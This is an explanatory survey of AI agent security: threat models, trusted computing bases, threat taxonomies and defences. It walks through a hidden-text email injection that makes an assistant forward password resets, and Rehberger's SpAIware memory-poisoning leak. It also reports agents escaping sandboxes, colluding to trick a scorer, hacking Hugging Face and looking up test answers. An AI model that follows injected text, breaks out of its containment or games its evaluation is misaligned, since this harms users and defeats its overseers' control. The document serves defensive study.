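# AI agent security: shared threat models, architectures and tools, and what remains unsolved

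## AI agents and the parts of a security argument

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a task by repeatedly choosing and calling tools, such as a mailbox search, a command line or a web browser. Examples include programs that write and test software, browse the web for their users or handle office mail. The definition isn't settled, but two recent descriptions cover nearly the same systems. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, gives a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes that the model calls tools in a loop.

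Agents need their own security literature because someone who fools an agent can make it send a message or delete a file, not just give a bad answer as a chatbot would. The subject covers attacks on agents and harm that agents do by mistake. Criminals' use of agents to break into other people's systems is a separate problem.

### The loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot open a mailbox or retain information between calls. Software called a harness adds these abilities.

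Suppose an email assistant can read incoming mail (including mail from strangers), search the inbox and send messages from the user's address. The user asks it to find the emails about Thursday's offsite meeting, summarise the decisions and send the summary to a colleague, Priya.

1. The harness puts together the text that the model will read, called the context. It contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool and the user's request.
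2. The model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs. Here it names the search tool and the word "offsite".
3. The harness runs the search, using the user's own access to the mailbox.
4. The harness adds the result, the text of the matching emails, to the context.
5. The model runs again on the longer context and proposes the next call. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps.

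The model has no direct access to the mailbox. It proposes an action in text and other software carries it out, so ordinary code could always check the proposal first and refuse it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) uses the term "action boundary" for all the interfaces where this happens: file access, command execution, network communication and changes to stored data. The trouble starts at step 4, when text written by a stranger is added to the same input as the user's request and the model processes the two together.

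Besides the model, the harness and the tools, an agent has memory and an execution environment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of memory: the context window, which holds the text of the current model call; a scratchpad for working notes; and a long-term store, usually a database. An attacker whose text reaches the long-term store can influence later tasks. The execution environment is the machine, or isolated part of one, where tool calls run, including its files, network connections and stored passwords. This environment largely determines how much damage a bad tool call can do.

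Writers on agents define the harness differently. *Harness Engineering* (2026) includes everything except the model, so safety controls are part of the harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists four necessary elements: the loop, the tool interface, context management, and control mechanisms such as limits and verification. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) requires only memory and tools to turn a model into an agent. The Frontier Model Forum treats guardrails, harness and tools as separate layers. For security, it is more useful to define the harness narrowly, as the software that manages prompts, memory, tool calls and the steps of a task. The sandbox and the permission check are then separate parts, and one can ask whether they still work when the harness fails.

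### How a hostile email redirects the assistant

Suppose a stranger sends the user a message with the subject "Offsite logistics". The message starts with a few harmless lines, followed by a paragraph in white type on a white background. This hidden paragraph tells the assistant to search the inbox for password-reset emails, forward them to an outside address and then carry on as normal. When the user asks for the offsite summary, the search returns the stranger's message along with the real ones. The harness adds its text to the context, and the model's next output is a search for password resets. The harness runs the search because the assistant is allowed to search the inbox. The model then calls the send tool, and the harness runs that too. The user gets the summary and notices nothing. The attacker needed only the user's email address, not a stolen password or a flaw in the mail server.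 Researchers have carried out similar attacks on commercial products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Prompt injection is an attack in which the model follows an attacker's text as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types text meant to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's text is in content that the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or the output of a tool. The victim of direct injection is usually the company that runs the service, while indirect injection tends to let a third party attack a user who has only made an ordinary request, such as asking for a summary.

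Banning an agent from acting on anything it finds in an email would stop the attack, but it would also prevent a lot of useful work. The user may well want the assistant to do whatever Priya asks in her last message, and an agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish wanted from unwanted cases by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

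### What a security argument contains

The standard form of a security argument is that a particular attacker cannot cause a particular harm as long as certain components work. Each of the basic terms of computer security describes one part of this argument.

An asset is something worth protecting. The assistant's user has at least two, the contents of the inbox and the power to send mail in the user's name. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sorts security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. The hostile email is an attempt at unauthorised release. A different email might get the assistant to delete an invoice, which is unauthorised modification, or fill the inbox with thousands of drafts, which is denial of use.

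An attacker is anyone who tries to cause such a violation. A threat model is a description of what needs protection, who attacks it, what the attacker can do and what the defender assumes can be trusted. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *threat modeling* more loosely, as a form of risk assessment that models the attack and defence sides of a system. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that security is a negative requirement, since the aim is to prevent every unauthorised use, and it is hard to show that one has anticipated every threat. A threat model in the stricter sense helps by limiting the security claim to specified attackers and capabilities. For example, a security argument about emails from strangers does not cover a thief who picks up the user's unlocked phone.

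The security policy is the set of rules for which actions and information flows are allowed. For example, a rule might let the assistant send messages only to people in the user's address book. The user, an administrator or the developer sets the policy. Outside content must not be able to widen it, because an attacker who controls that content could then change what the assistant is allowed to do.

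The trusted computing base (TCB) consists of the components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry covers all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce the policy. A component counts as "trusted" if its failure would break the guarantee, even if it is badly made, so the word misleads newcomers. Engineers try to keep the TCB small because someone has to review its code line by line. Normal use rarely reveals flaws in protection code, since few people attempt forbidden actions.

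Within the TCB, the reference monitor checks every requested action against the policy. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of one entry in NIST's catalogue of security controls, requires the monitor to be tamperproof, to run on every request, and to be small enough for complete analysis and testing.

Least privilege means that every program and every user works with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", in Saltzer and Schroeder's words. An assistant that only summarises mail should not be able to send it. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. If the assistant has a send tool that checks addresses but also a command line that can send mail, it can bypass the check by using the command line. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that remember an earlier approval instead of checking again, and wanted remembered approvals updated whenever authority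 changed. Christodorescu and colleagues rule out remembered approvals altogether.

Secure information flow concerns where data may go after someone has properly obtained it. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote of "putting strings on information". In their example, a tax adviser may see a client's income but may not pass it to a firm that prepares mailing lists. Similarly, the assistant may read the password-reset emails but must not let their contents reach a stranger. ADEPT, a system from Saltzer and Schroeder's time, labelled each output file with the highest classification among its inputs, an idea now used again to defend agents.

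### The same parts in Android

The Android operating system shows how these parts fit together in conventional software. The threat model in *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the phone runs hostile code, because people can install apps from any source, and that it also processes hostile files and web pages. Android therefore gives each app its own user ID and process, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps the apps apart. According to Android's official documentation, *Application Sandbox*, an app that tries to read another app's data or dial the phone without permission fails because it lacks the privileges. To break out of the sandbox on a properly configured device, an attacker generally has to compromise the kernel.

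Suppose a weather app needs the phone's location. It sends a request to the location service, which runs in another process. The location service sends the app's user ID to the permissions service, which checks whether that ID holds the location permission. The location service returns the coordinates only if it does. The result of the check is the same even if the app's developer is malicious or an attacker has taken over the app with a malformed image.

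Traditional desktop systems run each program with all the user's authority, which is why ransomware can encrypt the user's files without breaking any operating system rule. An email assistant with full access to the mailbox is in much the same position as a desktop program.

The table compares the Android request with a request from the email assistant. The last column treats the model as the untrusted component, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends.

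| Part | Weather app asks for the location | Email assistant asks to send a message |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The phone's location | The inbox, and the power to send in the user's name |
| Untrusted component | The app | The model |
| Boundary | The call from the app's process to the location service | The tool call |
| Policy | The permissions that the user has granted | For example, send only to people in the address book |
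| Reference monitor | The location service together with the permissions service | A check outside the model, before the send tool runs |
| TCB | The kernel, the system services and the record of permissions | The operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the check |

Android's permission check controls which data an app can access, but not where the app sends it. A weather app with the location permission and a network connection can pass the coordinates to anyone. Permissions also depend on the person who grants them. Since Android 6.0, apps have had to declare a sensitive permission in advance and then ask for it during use, because users could not judge well at installation whether to grant it. This decision is even harder with the assistant, because its job depends on what the user has just typed, while a weather app does one job and its developer can list what that job requires.

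### Deterministic and probabilistic controls

The location check is a deterministic control, which means it gives the same answer to the same request regardless of what the app is doing. For an agent, a deterministic control gives the same answer regardless of what text the model has read. Sandboxes, limits on file access and rules about outgoing network traffic are all deterministic controls. A probabilistic control works only with some probability. Examples include training a model to ignore instructions in emails and using a classifier, a model that looks for signs of attack in what the agent reads or writes.

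The distinction depends on whether an attacker's text can influence the result, and less on randomness than the names suggest. Developers can make a model always give the same output for the same text, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an attacker can still change the text until the model produces a prohibited action. This attack doesn't work against a check on the recipient's address, because the check doesn't take the attacker's text as input.

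Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a monitor that correctly refuses 99 per cent of unauthorised requests. That would be a good record against accidents, but an attacker who can send a thousand differently worded emails needs only one to succeed.

Deterministic controls enforce a rule even when the rule is badly chosen. The address-book rule fails if the attacker is a former colleague who is still listed, and it also stops the user from writing to a new client. The Frontier Model Forum doubts that such controls alone can balance security and usefulness well, and sees a role for classifiers alongside them. It also warns against relying on detection alone, and wants tools and actions to have firm limits that no text in the context can override.

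### Three levels of agreement

People who work on agent security can agree at three levels: the words they use, the assumptions they make about the attacker and about which components to trust, and the mechanisms they deploy. A glossary or a standard can establish shared words, and published threat models can establish shared assumptions. Establishing shared mechanisms requires examining the products' documentation, source code or behaviour under test.

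Two works use the term "trusted computing base" (TCB) with different assumptions about the model. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the model as a central part of the TCB in many agents, while *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* puts it outside the TCB. The works share several authors, including Earlence Fernandes and Somesh Jha, so a misunderstanding of the term is unlikely. Much of the difference arises because the first work largely describes how developers build agents now, while the second largely recommends how they should build them. Still, someone who knows only that an agent has a TCB cannot tell whether the user's safety depends on the model resisting a hostile email.

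NIST's catalogue defines the reference monitor precisely, but CSF Tools lists that control in none of the low, moderate or high baselines, the standard selections of controls for systems of increasing sensitivity. An organisation could adopt the full high baseline and share NIST's vocabulary without deploying a reference monitor of that kind.

Suppose two firms both promise least privilege for an email assistant. One gives the assistant a mailbox credential that can read but not send, and adds permission to send only for tasks that need it. The other writes in the system prompt that the assistant should send mail only when necessary. If a hostile email tells the assistant to forward messages while it is preparing a summary, the first firm's assistant cannot forward anything, while the second firm depends on the model to refuse.

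Shared assumptions do not guarantee shared mechanisms either. Both firms may accept that a model will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions and still build different products, because every limit on the assistant also inconveniences the user in some way, and their customers may tolerate different amounts of inconvenience.

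## Attackers that threat models assume

Most threat models in research on agents start with an outsider who can put text where an agent will read it, for example by sending an email, but who has no other access to the system. They differ on whether to also include the user, the supplier of a tool, whoever trained the model, or the model itself as an attacker.

### The attacker who controls content

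*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), a study of how agent frameworks decide whether to carry out a tool call, describes an adversary who "controls content, not code". This attacker can write an email, a web page or a support ticket, or influence what a tool returns, but cannot change the user's request, the system prompt, the harness or the model's weights. The attack enters through any tool that brings in outside text, such as the email assistant's search. The attacker aims to misuse access that the agent already has, for example by getting it to pay a refund into the attacker's account.

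*AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents, assumes that the user's request is benign, nobody has poisoned the training data and the attacker cannot touch the running software. It also assumes that the model is intact, though hostile text may mislead it.

Threat models also specify what the attacker knows. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) follows Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if its design is public. Its attacker knows the prompt templates and the available tools, but may or may not know the task. A colleague might know that the user will ask about Thursday's offsite, and can tailor a malicious email to that request. A stranger needs text that works whatever the user asks, so a defence that stops the stranger may still fail against the colleague.

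Threat models also differ in how much access to the model they assume the attacker has. Anyone can run computations on the weights of an openly published model, but outsiders can only send queries to a hosted one. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), an analysis of threats to the agent OpenClaw, assumes the attacker has no access to the model's internals. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) makes no assumption about this access, because the attack arrives through the agent's inputs whether or not the attacker has it.

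Papers differ more on what counts as success for this attacker. In *AgentSecBench*, an attack succeeds as soon as the model selects a forbidden action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts no violation if a check blocks the action before it runs. Suppose the email assistant tries to forward the password-reset emails and a check on the recipient blocks it. The first paper would count this as a successful attack, and the second as a working defence. Two products that behave identically could therefore have very different reported attack rates.

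The standard threat model fits one case badly. A user asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file, and an attacker who can edit the file adds items. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence against indirect injection, points out that the attacker needs no injection because the user has authorised whatever the list contains. Even a model that resisted every injection would therefore carry out the added items.

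### Assumptions on which threat models split

Some threat models don't assume that the user is honest. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) includes an attacker who writes the agent's task, alongside attackers who control outside content, stored memories or installed add-ons. When the user is the attacker, the provider's systems and other customers' data need protection, rather than the user's own inbox. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes this situation for code that its chat product runs on the company's servers, where isolation protects the infrastructure and keeps customers separate from one another.

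An honest user can also deliver an attacker's instructions. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher phished an Anthropic employee into giving a prepared prompt to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but it included a step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic calls this direct prompt injection because the text came through the user. That term usually implies that the user is the attacker, but here the user was the victim. Threat models will therefore classify this case differently depending on whether they sort attacks by channel or by who is responsible.

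Most work on injection also assumes that nobody has tampered with the model. Someone who can alter its training data or weights can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The email assistant might forward mail whenever a message contains a particular harmless phrase. A filter that looks for instructions in emails would find none, and training the model to ignore instructions would not remove the backdoor. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) classes this attacker as a supply-chain threat, along with people who compromise tools and frameworks.

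Two papers that treat the model as untrusted make opposite assumptions about tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* puts tools inside the trust boundary, while *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* generally leaves them outside the trusted computing base. If an email assistant's search tool is trustworthy, the defender has to worry only about the emails it returns. If it isn't, the tool may be hostile code that reads the inbox by itself, which a check on the model's proposed actions would miss. *MalTool* (2026) studies suppliers who upload malicious tools to a public platform without knowing which agents will install them.

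An agent can also receive text from other agents, and *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* treats their messages as untrusted, like email. Developers may be tempted to trust these messages more when both agents are their own. Anthropic warns that a main agent may trust a helper agent's report on a web page more than the page itself, even though the report can carry instructions from the page.

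A model can also misbehave without being attacked, and Anthropic lists this as a separate risk from misuse by users and attacks by outsiders. It has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task and look up the answers to a coding test in a project's history. In Anthropic's view, weaker models make more obvious errors, while stronger ones are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

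### Three scopes compared

In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST, asked companies and researchers how to secure agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) concerns agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. It focuses on risks that come from having a model in the system, and names three:

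- adversarial data, which may reach the model during training or in use;
- models with deliberately placed backdoors;
- uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability, for instance because they pursue the wrong objective.

The request excludes flaws that agents share with other software, such as faulty login checks, and feedback on the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

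The Frontier Model Forum focuses its brief on attacks against agents deployed for benign purposes, including prompt injection, gradual poisoning of an agent's memory, and compromised tools. It acknowledges that an agent can also cause harm by accident while trying to fulfil an ordinary request, and expects some of the same safeguards to help. Like NIST, it leaves out criminals who use agents against other people.

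*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* aims to prevent prohibited actions and information flows, whatever their cause. It neither assumes nor rules out that the model has a backdoor or a misaligned objective, and its security argument is meant to hold even if the operator replaces the model. However, all eleven attacks it analyses involve outside adversaries, so its evidence covers fewer causes than its claim does.

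| Cause of the harmful action | NIST | Frontier Model Forum | *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text that the agent reads | Named | Named, a central concern | Covered, and the focus of its case studies |
| Poisoned or backdoored model | Named | Not among its key attack vectors | Covered, without assuming it |
| Compromised tool | Not a category of its own | Named | Covered, since tools are generally untrusted |
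| Uncompromised model that does harm | Named | Noted, but not the focus | Covered, without assuming it |

NIST's list and the cause-neutral threat model cover mostly the same threats, but a defender using NIST's list has to consider whether the model has a backdoor, which is hard to rule out. With the cause-neutral model, the defender can leave that question open but has to write down exactly which actions are prohibited.

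### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 made it harder to separate attacks on agents from attacks by agents. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes many thousands of automated actions and unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company did not know whose agents they were and had told the police. It supposed that an attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open model without safeguards. If so, the case was the criminal misuse that both NIST and the Frontier Model Forum exclude.

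The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had been measuring its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string. It ran the agents in sandboxes, with reduced safeguards so that it could measure the most the models could do. The agents got around the isolation, exchanged messages between sandboxes that were meant to be separate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They later gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. An internal research model that OpenAI had never planned to release carried out most of these actions, and no human directed them.

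In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described models fixed on the narrow goal of finding solutions to the test. Later evidence complicated this explanation. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason in their transcripts was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

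Most agents had already obtained the hidden string by cheating, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would reject an answer obtained that way. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the break-in did not improve their scores. Impossible tasks seem to have been a major factor. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

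Agents also took on goals from one another. In one case, an agent noted in its reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and paused. It proceeded after another agent posted a go-ahead. Other agents declined to take part. The go-ahead resembles an indirect prompt injection, since text from a source with no authority changed what an agent did, but no outsider had written it.

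This evidence has limits. A model's written reasoning does not reliably show what drives it. Greenblatt's account covers little outside 7 to 13 July, and the investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the breach and the effectiveness of the safeguards. The incident is also weak evidence of how often a commercial product would act this way. In a later test, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Still, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

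The incident led to the AI model itself being added to the threat model as a possible attacker, because nobody had planted a hostile email or poisoned a tool. A defender who began by asking who controlled the content would have found no one to defend against. NIST had already listed misaligned behaviour six months earlier, but this time an outside company's servers had been compromised. In its technical report, OpenAI advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, recommends treating an agent as an insider threat, where "insider" describes its access, not its intent.

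### Agents that attack their own hosts

AI agents differ from human insiders in scale, speed and physical access. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call for systematic threat modelling of AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on. They argue that traditional security frameworks tend to be designed for either many users with little access or a few trusted people with a lot. Agents can have an employee's access and also be as numerous as outside users. They can make thousands of attempts in parallel at machine speed. But without human help they cannot plug in a USB device, follow someone through a secure door or read a password in a notebook.

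Gekker and colleagues mainly consider attacks in which a person or another AI system directs an agent. A dishonest employee might use an agent to make an action deniable, or a criminal group might use prompt injection to keep a foothold in a company. They propose a catalogue of what agents can and cannot do as attackers, threat models for different kinds of organisation, and exercises in controlled environments. They add that most of this work would also help if a model attacked with nobody directing it.

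The experts they consulted ranked this work fifth among 18 priorities for cost-effectiveness, but outside the top ten for importance. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for firms that sell security testing or agent monitoring.

### One defence for every cause

A bad action could come from a hostile email, a backdoor or the model's own objective, so a defence that works against all of them is attractive. A check that stops the email assistant from writing to strangers blocks the message whatever prompted it. Anthropic similarly argues that credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or the model. Its phishing exercise supports this approach. The model's safeguards looked for departures from what the user wanted, so they did not catch a request the user had typed. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network traffic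 and file access would have stopped the attack.

This reasoning holds only if the check itself keeps working, and some causes test it much harder than others. An injected assistant may only propose the action in the attacker's email. If the check refuses, the attack is over until the attacker sends another. An agent that keeps searching for a way to finish its task can respond to the refusal by trying other tools and eventually probing the check for flaws. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats the model as a possible attacker of the TCB. Every interface the model can reach must withstand hostile use, just as an operating system's kernel must safely handle any request from a malicious program.

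Some critics doubt that containment is achievable, because a capable enough agent will find a weakness in whatever confines it. The paper argues that the OpenAI incident doesn't prove this, because isolation failed there for lack of complete mediation, meaning that the controls did not cover every indirect path. That diagnosis is fair, but the remedy is difficult. If isolation depends on a service that many agents share, that service belongs in the trusted computing base (TCB), and a large general-purpose product is far too big for someone to review line by line. OpenAI's technical report advises against assuming that any single control is fully robust. It recommends overlapping, independent controls for prevention, detection and mitigation, including some against attacks on the controls themselves.

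Even defenders who aren't worried about misaligned models need such a strong trusted computing base (TCB). A hostile email can state a goal and leave a capable model to work out the steps. As Gekker and colleagues observe, whoever influences an agent gains a sophisticated actor already inside the target. How strong the TCB must be depends on how much the model searches for ways to reach its goal, and a model following injected instructions can search too.

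Blocking also fails when the policy permits the harmful action. CoSAI describes a consumer agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation while trying to book a class for its user. The agent had legitimate access to the booking service, and nothing limited it to its own user's reservations. A rule about whose bookings it could change would have helped where stronger isolation would not. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, describes a harder case in its response to NIST's request (Mallah, 2026, *NIST RFI Response*). In that case, an agent slowly gathers data, credentials and influence through steps that are each permitted. A monitor that judges one request at a time would allow them all.

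Even when a block works, the operator has to find out what caused the attempt. If a hostile email caused it, the operator can delete the email and keep using the model. But if the model has the wrong objective, it may try something similar on its next task. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and moved its weights to restricted storage.

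## Threat lists, standards and stated agreement

Several organisations publish lists of the ways AI agents fail or are attacked. The lists cover many of the same attacks, but some sort them by type of risk and others by the stage of the attack or the part of the system involved. An attack's category can help a security team decide where to look for a fix.

### How the lists sort threats

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published the current edition of its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, reproduces the ten headings, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives short descriptions. In outline:

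- ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack: hostile content changes what the agent is trying to do.
- ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation: the agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way.
- ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse: the agent reuses, extends or leaks access that it has inherited.
- ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities: a compromised tool, plugin or other agent changes behaviour or exposes data.
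- ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution: the agent runs unsafe code without isolation or review.
- ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning: hostile or false material gets into the stored data that the agent relies on.
- ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication: attackers can forge or alter messages between agents.
- ASI08, Cascading Failures: one fault spreads through connected agents.
- ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation: people rely on an agent more than they should, and someone takes advantage.
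- ASI10, Rogue Agents: an agent acts outside its intended role.

Some threat-list headings describe how an attacker gets in, such as a compromised supplier, while others describe a result, such as a cascading failure. A single attack therefore often fits several headings. For example, a hostile email that makes an assistant forward password resets is both a goal hijack and misuse of the send tool.

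*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes the Top 10 as part of a set of five OWASP documents. The set does not distinguish old risks from new ones consistently. The threat taxonomy, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), adds no new threat for supply-chain attacks or poisoned retrieval databases (the document collections an agent searches), because OWASP's earlier list for language models already covers both. The Top 10 gives supply chains their own heading and puts poisoned retrieval data under ASI06. The current versions of the taxonomy and the Top 10 date from the same month.

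MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its main headings, called tactics, are the attacker's aims at different stages, such as getting in, avoiding detection and carrying data out. Each tactic lists techniques for achieving it. An attack appears in ATLAS as a sequence of steps, which suits investigators reconstructing an incident. The scheme fits less well when there is no outside attacker, as with the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

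In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC and partners, 2026). The guidance has five categories of risk:

- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its job needs.
- Design and configuration risks come from an insecure set-up, such as checking permissions once at start-up instead of at each request.
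- Behaviour risks cover agents that act unexpectedly and agents that attackers manipulate.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services.
- Accountability risks arise because it is hard to work out afterwards why an agent did something.

The agencies illustrate their categories with scenarios, which overlap a good deal. In the scenario for behaviour risks, an organisation gives a patching agent write access to the whole file system. An insider from outside the IT team asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs as asked, because nothing checks whether the insider is allowed to order the deletion. A team guided by the "behaviour risks" heading might try to improve the agent's judgement, when a permission check would have stopped the attack.

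CoSAI's Risk Map, which grew out of Google's Secure AI Framework, links each risk to the components where it arises, the controls that reduce it and the party that should apply them, such as the model's developer or the company that uses the model. The map helps divide up work, since a company that buys an agent can see which risks its supplier will not handle.

Academic schemes often start from the structure of the system. *Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2025) divides it into layers, including user and access management, agent execution and control, data security, infrastructure security, and monitoring and audit. It assigns ATLAS tactics to these layers. For example, it places command and control, in which an attacker sets up a channel to direct a compromised system, in the execution and infrastructure layers. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026)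 instead describes each attack along several dimensions and uses these descriptions to evaluate access controls for agents. This avoids forcing an attack under one heading, but it doesn't give teams a short checklist.

Another approach is to extend STRIDE, an older Microsoft checklist whose letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. OWASP considers methods like STRIDE too tied to traditional software to use unchanged on agents, so it points practitioners to MAESTRO, an extension that examines an agent system layer by layer. OWASP chose not to build its own taxonomy on MAESTRO because MAESTRO also covers traditional threats and because a formal method can discourage newcomers.

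### SpAIware under each heading

In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack on the long-term memory of ChatGPT, the feature that carries information about a user from one conversation to the next. Rehberger called the attack SpAIware. It worked like this:

1. The user asks ChatGPT to work with a document that contains hidden instructions.
2. The instructions get ChatGPT to save a new entry in its memory.
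3. In later conversations, ChatGPT reads the entry and follows it. The entry tells ChatGPT to include an image in its replies, with the text of the conversation written into the image's web address.
4. The app tries to load the image, which sends the conversation to the attacker's server.

The user could close the document, start a new conversation the next day and still leak everything they typed.

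The table classifies the attack by the wording of each list's headings. It shows the planted memory and the leak separately because the lists differ most on whether these are one problem or two.

| List | The planted memory | The leak | Difference from OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 | ASI06, following an ASI01 goal hijack | No heading of its own | |
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, then poisoning of the agent's memory | Exfiltration | Name for the memory, substance for the leak |
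| Five Eyes guidance | Behaviour risks, as malicious exploitation | Behaviour risks, as misuse of legitimate access | Substance: no category for memory |
| CoSAI Risk Map | Prompt injection | Sensitive data disclosure | Substance: the leak is a risk in itself |
| *Securing Agentic AI Systems* | Data security and agent execution layers | Data security and infrastructure layers | Substance: sorts by place, not by type of attack |
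| STRIDE, extended by MAESTRO | Tampering, in the layer that holds the agent's data | Information disclosure, in the layer that runs the agent | Name for the memory, substance for the leak |
| *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* | One description along several dimensions | Part of the same description | Substance: no single heading |

A team can easily translate between different names for the same threat. Here, "tampering" with stored data and "memory poisoning" describe the same event.

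The lists differ in substance on whether memory is a separate risk. The Five Eyes guidance mentions memory as one of the components that give attackers more targets, but its categories treat manipulation of an agent mainly as prompt injection. A team that takes this view may check what enters the current conversation and never inspect what the agent stored last month. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-lead of the ASI06 entry, emphasizes agents that carry untrusted input forward. It describes MemoryTrap, a flaw that Cisco researchers found in Anthropic's Claude Code, so the problem is not limited to ChatGPT. Through this flaw, a routine developer workflow could lead to a persistent prompt injection.

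How a team classifies the leak also affects what it fixes, as OpenAI's response to SpAIware showed. OpenAI first closed Rehberger's report about the memory feature as a safety issue, not a security vulnerability. After Rehberger demonstrated the leak, OpenAI changed its Mac app so that images could no longer carry the data out, but a hostile document could still write to memory. That fix makes sense if the attack is classified as data disclosure, but it addresses only half the attack if it is classified as memory poisoning (ASI06). Conversely, a team that guards only the memory leaves the image channel open to any injection in the current conversation. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* rates the OWASP documents as strong on memory poisoning but only moderate on data leakage.

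In October 2026, NIST and two of the Five Eyes agencies, the NSA and CISA, published practices for handling a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions caused by a prompt injection count as instructed, because an adversary gave the instruction. The definition therefore excludes SpAIware, which would be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, but includes the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. The distinction is sensible, but responders may not know which kind of incident they have until they find the document containing the injection.

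### What companies and researchers told NIST

A threat list records what its contributors could agree on. NIST's January 2026 request for information put one set of questions to a wider group, though many respondents answered only some of them. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-5) reports wide agreement that agents present novel security threats, that security concerns are a barrier to adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity remain relevant but need adapting. Respondents also saw roles for government in publishing implementation guidance, helping organisations share information and promoting standards.

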